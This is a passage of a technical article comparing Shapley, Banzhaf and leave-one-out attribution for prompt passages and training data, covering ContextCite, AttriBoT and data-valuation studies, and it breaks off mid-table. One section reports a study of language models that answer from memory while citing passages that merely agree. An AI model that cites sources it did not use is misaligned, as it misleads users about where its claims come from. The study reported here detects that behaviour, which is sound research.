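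Symmetry, not efficiency, requires the members of an AND or OR to share the credit equally. Crediting participants in one fixed order of arrival is also efficient, but it gives all the credit for an AND to the last member to arrive.

The weighted Shapley value is a less extreme alternative. It assigns each participant a weight and divides every interaction term in proportion to its members' weights. Suppose participant 1 has weight 3 and participant 2 has weight 1. For a two-way AND, they receive 3/4 and 1/4. For a two-way OR, each first receives its single term of 1, and then they share the correction of −1 in the same proportions, which leaves 1/4 and 3/4. The scores add up to the total effect in both cases, and they now distinguish AND from OR.

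Fried proves that the scores for all possible positive weights together determine every interaction term. The semivalues can't do this with four or more participants, because they treat all participants alike. But anyone who reports only one set of weighted scores needs a reason, independent of the measurements, for giving participant 1 three times the weight of participant 2.

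## Banzhaf values as a straight-line fit to random removals

An exact Banzhaf or Shapley value needs the outcome for every possible set, and a prompt with 30 sentences has more than a billion sets. Experimenters instead delete random groups of sentences, record what happens, and fit a simple formula to the results. The simplest formula predicts the outcome with a constant plus a fixed amount for each participant that is present:

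prediction for S = c + Σ bᵢ, summed over all i in S

If c and the coefficients bᵢ minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ sets, with every set weighted equally, then each bᵢ is participant i's Banzhaf value.

The reason is that, for any other participant j, exactly half of the sets with participant i include j, and so do half of the sets without i. The other coefficients therefore don't affect bᵢ, which is the average outcome with i minus the average outcome without i. Every set without i can be paired with the same set plus i, so this difference is i's average marginal contribution. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) shows that bᵢ stays the same even if the formula leaves out all the other participants.

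The average prediction must equal the average outcome, and each participant is present in half of the sets, so the constant c is the average outcome minus half the sum of the Banzhaf values.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) traces the result to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman, who published it in 1992. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Kernel Banzhaf* that their regression is new because the 1992 version covers only outcomes that are 0 or 1 and never fall when a participant joins. Marichal and Mathonet mention no such restriction, and their formula covers any numerical outcome, so the general result dates from 2010 at the latest.

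### Where the missing quarter goes

Suppose a model needs all three of its passages. The average outcome over the eight possible sets of passages is 1/8 and each Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the constant in the straight-line fit is 1/8 − 3/8 = −1/4.

| Passages present | Number of sets | Outcome | Banzhaf line | Shapley line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
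| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Banzhaf line rises by 3/4 between no passages and three, while the outcome rises by 1. The line is 1/2 too low at the full set and 1/4 too low at the empty set, and the difference between these errors is the missing 1/4. If an error is the outcome minus the prediction, then for any outcome

total effect − sum of Banzhaf values = error at N − error at ∅

The total effect depends on only two sets, and the fit weights them no more heavily than any other set. With ten participants, they are 2 of the 1,024 sets.

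For a three-way OR, the coefficients are again 1/4, but the constant is 1/2. The line again rises by 3/4, from 1/2 to 5/4, so it is too high at both ends. An experimenter who reports only the coefficients therefore can't distinguish the AND from the OR, but the constant differs between them. It is below the true outcome when everything is removed for the AND, and above it for the OR.

A straight line also fits joint effects among many participants badly. It explains n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance in the outcome of an n-way AND, which is 3/7 for three participants and about 1% for ten.

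The Shapley value comes from a different fit. Marichal and Mathonet credit Abraham Charnes and colleagues with showing that it gives the best straight line among those that match the total effect, for a particular choice of weights. A set of s participants out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the line through both ends. In the three-way AND, symmetry then leaves only one possible line, with a coefficient of 1/3 for each passage. Its squared errors over the eight sets add up to 5/3, compared with 1/2 for the Banzhaf line. The Shapley line gets the total right and predicts the typical set worse.

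We can also weight each set by its probability when every participant is present independently with probability p. Guoli Ding and colleagues solved this version, and Marichal and Mathonet show that its coefficients are the weighted Banzhaf values of the previous section. At p = 0.9, the line for the three-way AND has a constant of −1.458 and three coefficients of 0.81, which sum to 2.43. It predicts 0.972 for the full set, where the true value is 1, and −1.458 for the empty set, where the true value is 0. As p approaches 1, the line fits the outcomes near the full set more closely, and its coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores.

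### Fitting the line to a sample

Liu, Witter and colleagues' Kernel Banzhaf method fits the line to a random sample of sets. Whenever it measures a set S, it also measures N∖S, the set of everyone else. Each participant is in exactly one of the two sets, so the fit depends only on the difference v(S) − v(N∖S), and anything that raises both outcomes equally cancels out.

Liu, Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 measurements per feature. They used decision-tree models, for which a faster algorithm gives the exact Banzhaf values. The median squared error was at most 0.12% of the squared size of the true values. The error was 0.2% to 1.7% when they estimated each value separately, and 3.7% to 5.5% for a data valuation method that reuses every sample for every feature.

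Their guarantee requires a number of measurements that grows only slightly faster than the number of participants, but it allows a larger error when the outcome is further from a straight line. Estimating the Banzhaf values more accurately also doesn't make them add up to the total effect.

### How ContextCite scores a prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply a fit of this kind to prompts. Their participants are usually sentences, and the method works as follows:

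1. The model answers a question with the full prompt, and the experimenter keeps this response fixed.
2. For each random ablation, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each sentence stays. All subsets are equally likely, so about half of the sentences remain on average, though the number varies.
3. The experimenter measures the probability p that the model would give the original response to the shortened prompt, and converts it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
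4. A regression called LASSO fits a constant and one coefficient per sentence. It adds a penalty for large coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. The coefficients are the scores.

The experiments used between 32 and 256 ablations. In one example, 32 were enough for an article of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but LASSO can when only a few sentences matter. The number of ablations LASSO needs is proportional to the number of relevant sentences and grows only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

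If ContextCite measured every subset and used no penalty, these coefficients would be the exact Banzhaf values for the log odds. Its scores differ from those values because it measures only a small sample of subsets and because the LASSO penalty shrinks the scores. The penalty matters most for large groups, because a ten-way AND gives each member only 1/512 of the effect and LASSO eliminates small coefficients first.

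Banzhaf values exist for any outcome, so using log odds involves no approximation, but it changes which interactions there are to explain. Suppose the odds of the response are 1 to 1,000 without any passages, and each of two passages multiplies them by ten. On the log-odds scale, the two effects add up with no interaction. On the probability scale, the outcome is 0.001 with no passages, 0.010 with either one alone and 0.091 with both, so an AND interaction makes up about 80% of the total effect.

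In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both changed the log odds by about the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that straight-line fits often predicted the effects of random removals well in question answering and summarisation. They suspect the fit is less faithful when the participants are single words, because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

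ContextCite also compares its equal weighting with Kernel SHAP, a regression that estimates Shapley values with the weights given above. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the response more than removing those that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when the number of ablations was small. This is evidence that ContextCite finds influential sentences, but the test doesn't measure whether the scores add up to the total effect. The fit doesn't require them to, so converting the scores to percentages may not give each sentence's share of that effect.

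### What random halves fail to find

Random ablations work poorly when an effect needs many passages at once. If a model needs all ten of its passages, an ablation keeps all ten with probability 1/1,024. The chance that 64 ablations ever include the complete set is

1 − (1023/1024)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.06

In the other 94% of runs, every measured outcome is the same, so the best-fitting line is flat and all ten passages score zero. Even with 256 ablations, the chance of including the complete set is only about 22%. Ten copies of the same passage cause the same problem, because the outcome changes only when an ablation deletes every copy. In a real model, the log odds would vary slightly from set to set, so the scores would not be exactly zero, but they would reflect those small variations instead of the joint effect.

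Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the straight line to fit poorly when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest keeping a few ablations out of the fit and checking how well the scores predict them. This check is likely to miss the problem in the ten-passage case, because the held-out ablations probably lack at least one passage too, and a flat line predicts them perfectly. Running the model once with the full prompt and once with no passages is more informative, because it shows that the total effect is 1 even though the scores sum to 0.

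Smaller groups are much easier to find. An ablation includes both members of a pair a quarter of the time, and 64 ablations have an 87% chance of including a whole group of five at least once. When a single entry is responsible, few samples are enough. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested models on 500 lookup tasks in which they had to retrieve a value from a long list of keys and values. ContextCite's accuracy was 81% to 83% with 8 ablations and 100% with 64.

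### Faster leave-one-out scores for passages

Leave-one-out has no sampling problem of this kind, because it tests every removal directly. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply it to the log-probability of the original response, which takes 99 runs of the model for a prompt with 98 sentences. They made the calculation more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts:

- The model reuses its stored calculations for the text before the removed passage, which saves about half of the work.
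- A smaller model from the same family scores the passages in place of the large one.
- The method scores whole paragraphs first, keeps only the highest, and then scores the sentences inside them.

The paragraph step assumes that the sentence scores in a paragraph add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole paragraph. On Hotpot QA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the summed scores and the paragraph's effect had a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging evidence of additivity on real prompts, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. The correlation would be just as high if the sentence scores always summed to twice the paragraph's effect.

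The assumption also covers interactions within a paragraph but not between paragraphs. If two paragraphs each state the answer, removing either one changes little, so the method may discard both before it scores any sentences. If it keeps only one, that paragraph's sentences can get high scores because its duplicate is no longer in the shortened prompt. The main accuracy test would not count discarding both as a mistake, because it measures how well the shortcuts recover passages with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores, and neither duplicate has one.

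*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model evaluations further. It assigns each passage a number w, where 0 leaves the passage in place, 1 removes it, and values in between partly mask the model's attention to it. The algorithm measures how the output responds to small random changes in all the w values and uses the results to predict the effect of removing each passage completely. For a fixed accuracy, the number of model evaluations does not depend on the length of the prompt. The paper proves that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer.

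The guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly enough to the dials. The experiment was small, with a model of about one billion parameters and twelve passages. Only one passage contained the answer, so the experiment didn't test redundancy. Liaw and colleagues scored that passage exactly and estimated the rest. A better estimate wouldn't help with redundancy anyway, because the exact leave-one-out scores for an OR are all zero.

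Published comparisons disagree about whether leave-one-out or ContextCite is better, partly because they test different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed up to five top-ranked sentences together, and also checked predictions for random ablations. ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out overall, although leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method when only one sentence is removed. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead checked whether the top-ranked sentence was one the dataset marks as evidence. Its method removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for each word of the response shift. The method's accuracy was about 10.7% higher on average than that of earlier methods, including ContextCite. Leave-one-out can pick a relevant sentence even when several sentences form an AND, since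 each of them gets full credit.

### Testing whether a claim came from the passages

A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They labelled the original claim as coming from the passages if the model repeated the false value, and from memory if it kept the true one. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

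They then tested whether attribution scores could separate the two kinds of claim without the edited passages. They measured this by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used for backup heads. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Models tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | six | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| Removing all the passages together | six | 0.619 to 0.751 |
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | one (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.507 |

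Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the only model where both it and ContextCite were run. That model had only 35 claims from memory, and ContextCite's 95% interval runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so the difference between the two methods is not meaningful.

Abbas and colleagues believe that redundancy causes the weak results. When one passage is removed, the model can still get the value from another passage or from memory, so the probability hardly drops, whichever source it originally used. The figures fit this explanation, since removing all the passages together, which eliminates the redundancy between them, separated the claims better than leave-one-out did. Removing the passages can't remove the model's memory, though.

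The study tests the scores only indirectly, because its labels concern memory and the passages as a whole, not which passage mattered. A method could therefore rank the passages perfectly and still fail the test. Memory isn't a participant, since it is present in every set, including the empty one. If the model would give the right date without passages, v(∅) is already high and the total effect is small. The Shapley values would then also be small on average, even if the model had copied the date from a passage.

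Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of these cases. The best detectors compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, and reached an average AUROC of about 0.79. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even these detectors measure what the model knew rather than what it used.

A more direct test is to compare the scores with exact values for the same prompt. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with ten documents per question, few enough to measure all 1,024 sets. They compared several methods, including leave-one-out, ContextCite and Kernel SHAP, with exact Shapley values, and report that redundant and complementary documents make the scores less accurate and harder to interpret. They also write that Shapley's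 axioms, including efficiency, generally fail in this setting because the log-probability of a response is not additive across documents. But efficiency only requires the values to add up to the total effect, and exact Shapley values do so whether or not the outcome is additive.

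## When only the ranking matters: noise, cost and the limits of that defence

Someone cleaning a training set needs to know which examples to remove first, so a wrong total does no harm as long as the worst examples rank last. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use this argument to drop efficiency, the requirement that attributions add up to the total effect. They add that the usual outcome, a model's test accuracy, is not money to be divided, and that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

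If attributions don't have to add up to the total effect (the efficiency axiom), any semivalue is allowed, and choosing one requires another criterion. Wang and Jia choose the Banzhaf value because, of all semivalues, its ranking is the most robust to noise.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

The participants here are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. A neural network starts from random weights and learns from random batches, so training it twice on the same examples gives different accuracies. Wang and Jia scored images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in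 the top or bottom group stayed there in all five runs, even when the group was half of the data.

Their explanation rests on a quantity they call the safety margin. Take two examples i and j, and suppose that i is better than j at every set size, in the sense that

average of v(S∪i) − v(S∪j) over all sets S of size s ≥ τ, for every s from 0 to n − 2

where S contains neither i nor j, and τ is some positive number. The safety margin is the smallest change in the outcomes that could reverse the order of such a pair. Wang and Jia measure the change by squaring the error in each of the 2ⁿ outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root.

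| Rule | Safety margin | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n−2, s)), summed over s = 0 to n − 2 | 5.8τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16τ |

(All three margins should be smaller by a factor of √2. Under leave-one-out, for example, moving two outcomes by τ/2 each is enough to produce a tie. The comparison between the rules stays the same.)

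No semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. An adversary can reverse a pair most easily by disturbing the outcomes with the largest weights, and Banzhaf weights every set equally, so no outcome is more vulnerable than another. The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, but so does the total noise. If each outcome has a typical error of σ, the 2ⁿ errors together have a size of about σ × 2^(n/2). The Banzhaf margin grows at the same rate, so the rule tolerates about the same error per outcome however many examples there are, while the other two margins do not grow as fast as the noise.

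*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reaches a similar result for the scores themselves rather than their ranking. The participants here are a model's input features. If the outcomes change by a total of δ, measured as above, the scores change by at most δ times a constant that depends on the rule. For n features, the constant is √(n+1) for leave-one-out, √(2/n) for Shapley and 1/2^(n/2−1) for Banzhaf. With ten features, these are 3.32, 0.447 and 0.0625. Banzhaf has the smallest constant among semivalues, and Shapley has the smallest among efficient rules that keep each score between the participant's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Requiring efficiency also keeps the constant for such rules from exceeding 2, while the constant for leave-one-out grows without limit as features are added.

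The three rules are equally robust when noise is measured by the largest change in any single outcome. Suppose that change is at most δ. Raising every outcome that includes participant i by δ, and lowering every other outcome by δ, adds 2δ to each of i's marginal contributions, so any weighted average of them also rises by 2δ. Lin and colleagues obtain the same bound of 2√n × δ on the change in the whole list of scores under all three rules. Their main guarantees, about small changes to a model or its input, use this measure, so they are not a reason to prefer Banzhaf.

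In a later experiment, Li and Yu compared the Banzhaf value, which uses p = 1/2, with weighted Banzhaf values at other probabilities p and found that Banzhaf was not always the most robust. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible noise. In practice, if training noise is larger for small sets than for large ones, a higher p may give a more stable ranking.

### Reusing every measurement

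Cost is the other practical argument for Banzhaf, because each measurement of v(S) may require training a model. The direct method picks a random set, measures the outcome with and without example i, and uses the difference only for i's score. Wang and Jia instead measure random sets in which each example is present with probability 1/2, and calculate

estimated score of i = average outcome of the sampled sets with i − average outcome of those without i

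Every measurement now contributes to every score. The number of measurements needed to bring all n scores within ε of their true values with high probability is proportional to n log(n) / ε² for the direct method and log(n) / ε² for the new one. Wang and Jia prove that no choice of sampling probabilities makes this subtraction give Shapley values. It does give weighted Banzhaf values if the experimenter includes each example with probability p.

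The saving comes with added noise, because the sets with i differ from the sets without i in many other ways. The direct method avoids this noise by comparing each set with itself plus i. Wang and Jia's estimator converged faster than the direct method on a synthetic dataset of ten examples, but in the Kernel Banzhaf tests described earlier, its errors were larger than those from estimating each value separately. Which method works better depends on how much outcomes vary from set to set compared with a typical marginal contribution.

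The error ε is also absolute, whereas Banzhaf scores are tiny for effects that need many participants together. A member of a ten-way AND scores 1/512 and an irrelevant participant scores 0, so guaranteeing their order requires ε to be at most half that gap, or 1/1,024. Then 1/ε² is about a million, although eleven participants have only 2,048 possible sets.

Newer methods further weaken the argument about computation by reducing how much other rules need. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that Wang and Jia's estimator and many Shapley estimators share one structure. Each relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a simple stand-in for the outcome whose scores are easy to calculate, and uses random measurements to correct for the difference between the stand-in and the real outcome. Their own method,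 which works for Shapley values and other semivalues, uses some of its measurements as a pilot sample to choose both the stand-in and the sets to measure next. It had a lower average squared error than existing estimators with the same total number of measurements.

### Finding mislabelled examples

A steady ranking can still be a bad one, so Wang and Jia also tested whether the scores could be used to find labelling errors. In each of 13 datasets, they mislabelled a random 10% of the examples, scored all the examples, and flagged the lowest-scoring 10%. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which here equals the proportion of wrong labels caught, because they flagged as many examples as they had mislabelled. Random flagging would score about 0.10.

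| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.22 | 0.152 | not tested |
| Click | 0.096 | 0.206 | 0.116 | not tested |
| Pol | 0.097 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Fraud | 0.157 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Wind | 0.073 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CPU | 0.107 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as the best overall. It caught more wrong labels than Shapley on eight datasets, including all four with at least 1,000 examples, fewer on four, and the same number on one. On the nine smaller datasets, Banzhaf led by 0.04 or less on four and trailed by 0.09 to 0.21 on another four. On CIFAR-10, it still missed 78% of the wrong labels, even though its ranking was much steadier there.

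Leave-one-out did little better than chance on most datasets. Beta Shapley values that favour large sets (α = 1, β = 4) also did poorly, catching 12% to 22% of the wrong labels on eight of the nine small datasets. Both results fit Kwon and Zou's argument that noise hides one example's contribution to a large set.

Wang and Jia also used the scores to decide how often each example should appear in training. Banzhaf gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.642 with Banzhaf weights, 0.635 with Shapley weights and 0.609 with equal weights. This use needs more than a ranking, because the gaps between the scores determine the weights, but it doesn't depend on the scores' total.

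There is a good reason why a wrong total does no damage when the task is to find bad data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, consider a dataset in which replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the outcome, whatever other examples are present. They prove that the highest Shapley values then pick out the best possible set of that size, namely the clean examples. The ranking part of the argument carries over to every semivalue. The difference between the scores of a clean example j and a bad example i is

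Σ [weight of S + weight of S∪i] × [v(S∪j) − v(S∪i)], summed over all S that contain neither

Here the "weight" of a set means the weight that the rule gives to a marginal contribution to that set. No term is negative, so a bad example can tie with a clean one but never rank above it. The argument doesn't rely on efficiency.

Efficiency can even be a drawback when irrelevant data are added. In an example from *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), adding noise points to a dataset lowered the total Shapley value of the original points by over 25%. The original points' Banzhaf values did not change, and the noise points had Banzhaf values of zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a point using the k training points closest to it. A distant training point affects the label only when few closer ones are present, which happens mainly in the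 small sets that Shapley weights heavily and Banzhaf gives almost no weight.

### Why large AND effects escape the guarantee

The safety-margin theorem assumes that i beats j by at least τ at every set size. Members of a large AND don't satisfy this condition. Suppose a model needs ten passages to answer a question and an eleventh is irrelevant. Replacing the irrelevant passage with one of the ten helps the model answer only when the other nine are all present. The average difference is 1 when S contains all nine and 0 for every smaller S, so no positive τ works and the theorem doesn't apply to this pair.

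To calculate the effect of noise here, we assume that each of the 2,048 measured outcomes has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we calculate the scores from all of them. The gap below is the score of one needed passage minus the score of the irrelevant one.

| Rule | True gap | Standard deviation of its error | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.141 | 7.1 |
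| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.0215 | 4.6 |
| Banzhaf | 0.00195 | 0.00625 | 0.31 |

Banzhaf has by far the smallest error, as the theorems predict, but the gap between its scores for a needed passage and the irrelevant one is even smaller than that error. If the errors are normally distributed, Banzhaf would rank a given needed passage above the irrelevant one only about 62% of the time, while the other two rules would almost always get the order right.

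For an AND with n members and one irrelevant participant, the gap between a member's Banzhaf value and the irrelevant participant's is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The standard deviation of the error in that gap is 2σ/2^(n/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each outcome. Each additional member halves the gap but reduces the error by only about 30%, so the ranking becomes less reliable as members are added, even though the number of measurements doubles with each one.

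For an OR among ten passages, the Shapley and Banzhaf figures are the same as for the AND, but leave-one-out has a gap of zero and can't separate the passages. So the steadiest rule depends on the kind of effect. Banzhaf averages away the most noise if one example is slightly better than another whatever other examples are included, as a correctly labelled example usually is compared with a mislabelled one. But when the whole difference comes from one set out of a thousand, that averaging also removes the signal.

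### A different rule can give a different order

Wang and Jia's point about multiplying the scores doesn't apply to switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values, because one set of values is not a constant multiple of the other. The Banzhaf value shrinks the joint effects of large groups much more than those of small groups, so a participant's rank depends on the size of the groups in which it matters.

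Let five participants produce an AND effect worth 10, and let a sixth add 1 whatever else is present. The total effect is 11.

| Rule | Each of the five | The sixth | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 0 | 1 | the sixth |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 1 | the sixth |
| Shapley | 2 | 1 | the five |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 1 | the five |

The Banzhaf values sum to 4.125. Rescaling them to sum to 11 gives each of the five 1.67 and the sixth 2.67, which corrects the total without changing the ranking. Under a weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability p, each of the five scores 10p⁴, so they rank above the sixth once p exceeds about 0.56.

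Neither order is right for every decision, so a user who needs only the ranking still has to know which decision it is for. If one participant has to go, it should be the sixth, since removing it lowers the total by 1 and removing any other lowers it by 10. If only four can stay, the sixth must be among them, because four members of the AND produce nothing.

The Shapley order also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. If we report the natural logarithm log(1 + v) instead of v in the same example, better sets still get higher numbers, but the five now have Shapley values of 0.38 each and the sixth has 0.59, so the order reverses. The leave-one-out scores are 1.79 and 0.09, in the same order as before. Leave-one-out ranks participants by how low v(N∖i) falls, and no increasing transformation can change that order.

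Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tested how much such choices matter on real data. They varied three things that analysts often settle without much thought:

- whether to train a model on very small sets or to treat those sets as if they were empty
- whether to measure regression error as a mean square or as its square root
- how heavily to count false positives against true positives

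Banzhaf rankings barely moved when the treatment of small sets changed, because those sets have so little weight, whereas Shapley rankings moved a lot. Under the other two changes, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings. A filter that drops only the lowest-ranked 10% would keep between 2% and 5% of the examples under one choice and drop them under another. An analyst could also, as Diehl and Wilson point out, pick whichever defensible choice favours a particular group of examples, and resistance to random noise does not prevent this.

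### Choosing a set brings the sum back

Keeping the m examples with the highest scores is the same as choosing the set of m examples whose scores have the largest sum. So although the method seems to use only the ranking, it works only if a larger sum goes with a better outcome for the set, and a ranking of individual examples can't ensure that.

Wang, Yang and colleagues give an example with three organisations that hold training data. In the first case, each holds a different third of the data a model needs, so a model trained on data from any two has an accuracy of 2/3. In the second, organisations 1 and 2 hold the same two thirds and organisation 3 holds the rest. Organisations 1 and 2 together reach 2/3, but 1 and 3 reach 1. Every Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. Every Banzhaf value is also 1/3, because only two organisations hold duplicate data. A buyer can't tell from these scores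 whether to avoid pairing organisations 1 and 2.

They turn this into a general theorem about any procedure that uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two datasets is better. Any such procedure has one worst-case probability of being right when the second dataset is better and another when it is not. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf. The theorem allows every outcome function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, so it shows that good selection needs some structure in the data, not that selection always fails.

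Experiments on ordinary data suggest that the structure is often missing. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, selected training examples from natural datasets without adding any errors. Selecting the examples with the highest Shapley values could be worse than selecting at random, and selecting those with the highest Banzhaf values could be no better than random. When they added wrong labels to two text datasets, selection by Shapley value improved as the proportion of wrong labels grew. This fits the theorem about clean and bad examples, which applies to finding bad data but not to choosing among good data.

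Tian and colleagues trace the problem to giving each example a single score, when it may help with some test items and not others. Ten near-copies can all score highly because they help with the same items, and choosing the top ten then neglects the other items. They instead calculate a separate Shapley value for each test item, based on whether the model gets that item right, and build the selection one example at a time. For each item, they add up the Shapley values of the examples chosen so far and convert the sum with a curve that flattens as the sum grows, so further examples add little for an item the model probably already gets right. They then add the example that most raises the total of these converted sums over all items.

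The extra scores require no further training, because accuracy is already an average over test items. Once the scores were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds. The method beat selection by ordinary Shapley values at every selection size tested, and it also improved selection by Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Since it helps even Shapley values, which add up to the total effect, the other scores' failure to add up can't be the main cause of the selection failures.

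### Rules that give up linearity too

If we average Tian and colleagues' separate scores over the test items, we get the ordinary Shapley values back, because of linearity, and the improvement disappears. Li and colleagues also trace the failures of Shapley rankings to linearity. They judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which is the sum of the outcomes after each participant is added, from the top of the ranking down. In the six-participant example above, the Shapley order gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 11 = 21, and the Banzhaf order gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 11 = 16.

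They found two outcome functions for four participants where the Shapley order is the best possible for each function separately. When the functions are added, their Shapley values add up too, but the resulting order is the worst possible for the combined function. Its inclusion AUC is −30, compared with 0 for the best order. A random search found the example immediately, so such cases are not hard to find, though real data may not resemble them.

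Li and colleagues' alternative changes the straight-line fit from the previous section by raising the errors to a power other than 2, such as 5 or 10, or by minimizing only the largest error. The constant in the formula stays free, so the scores need not sum to the total effect. For any power other than 2, the rule is no longer linear when there are more than two participants. It still gives null participants a score of zero and interchangeable participants equal scores.

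Higher powers penalize the worst-fitting sets more. For an AND, these include the full set, which is the only one where the effect occurs. In the six-participant example, minimizing the largest error gives each of the five a score of 2 and the sixth a score of 1, the same as Shapley. A rule can therefore drop efficiency without ranking the members of a large AND as low as Banzhaf does.

Li and colleagues compared these rules on 12 datasets. The participants were the input features of tree-based prediction models. The figures below are average inclusion AUCs, where higher is better. The Beta Shapley column shows the best of ten versions, one of which is the Shapley value.

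| Dataset | Fifth power | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| jannis | 27.27 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| FOTP | 33.50 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| letter | 2.48 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| pendigits | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| spambase | 26.74 | 26.67 | 26.83 |
| credit | 3.29 | 3.37 | 3.36 |

The fifth-power rule beat Banzhaf on 11 of the 12 datasets, by about 11% on jannis and 34% on letter but by 2% or less on seven of the others. Banzhaf beat the best Beta Shapley version, and therefore the Shapley value, on eight. These results support the view that a ranking doesn't need efficiency. They don't show that efficiency is harmful, because the egalitarian least core, which keeps efficiency and drops only linearity, came first on two datasets. Rules that drop both properties came first on eight, and Beta Shapley came first on the other two.

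## When the scores must add up, and why rescaling does not repair them

Attributions must add up to the total effect when they are used to divide money, though a ranking is enough for finding mislabelled examples. Suppose a search company pays $100 for each answer and splits it among the publishers whose passages produced it. If an answer needs all ten of its passages, each from a different publisher, leave-one-out awards every publisher the full $100, so the company owes $1,000, while the Banzhaf values total only $1.95. If the ten passages are copies of each other, leave-one-out awards nothing and the Banzhaf values still total $1.95.

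*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that efficiency allows us to read scores as a distribution of the total. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of methods for ranking the members of a network, describes the Banzhaf value as unsuitable for dividing payoffs.

### Percentages and comparisons between outputs

Scores reported as percentages must also add up to 100%. In the (A or B) and C example, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. A reader told that passage C explains 75% of the answer will assume that 25% is left for A and B, but their scores add up to 50%.

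Percentages can be meaningless even when the scores add up to the total effect. In the earlier counterweight example, the main part contributes 10 and the counterweight subtracts 7 from that. The Shapley values are 6.5 for the main part and −3.5 for the counterweight. They sum to the total effect of 3, but as percentages of it they are 217% and −117%, which can't be read as shares.

The percentages are also shares of the total effect, not of the whole output. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained language models on cybersecurity texts and then tested how attribution methods score passages that repeat this material. Without any passages, Qwen3-8B answered 53.8% of the test questions correctly before the training and 96.8% after it, so passages could then add at most 3.2 percentage points. A passage with half the credit for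 that gain would account for at most 1.6 points.

Comparing scores between outputs is unreliable because the error depends on how many participants work together. Suppose two answers are each worth 1. The first needs two passages, one of which publisher X supplies. The second needs five passages, all of which publisher Y supplies.

| Rule | X's score | Y's scores, added up |
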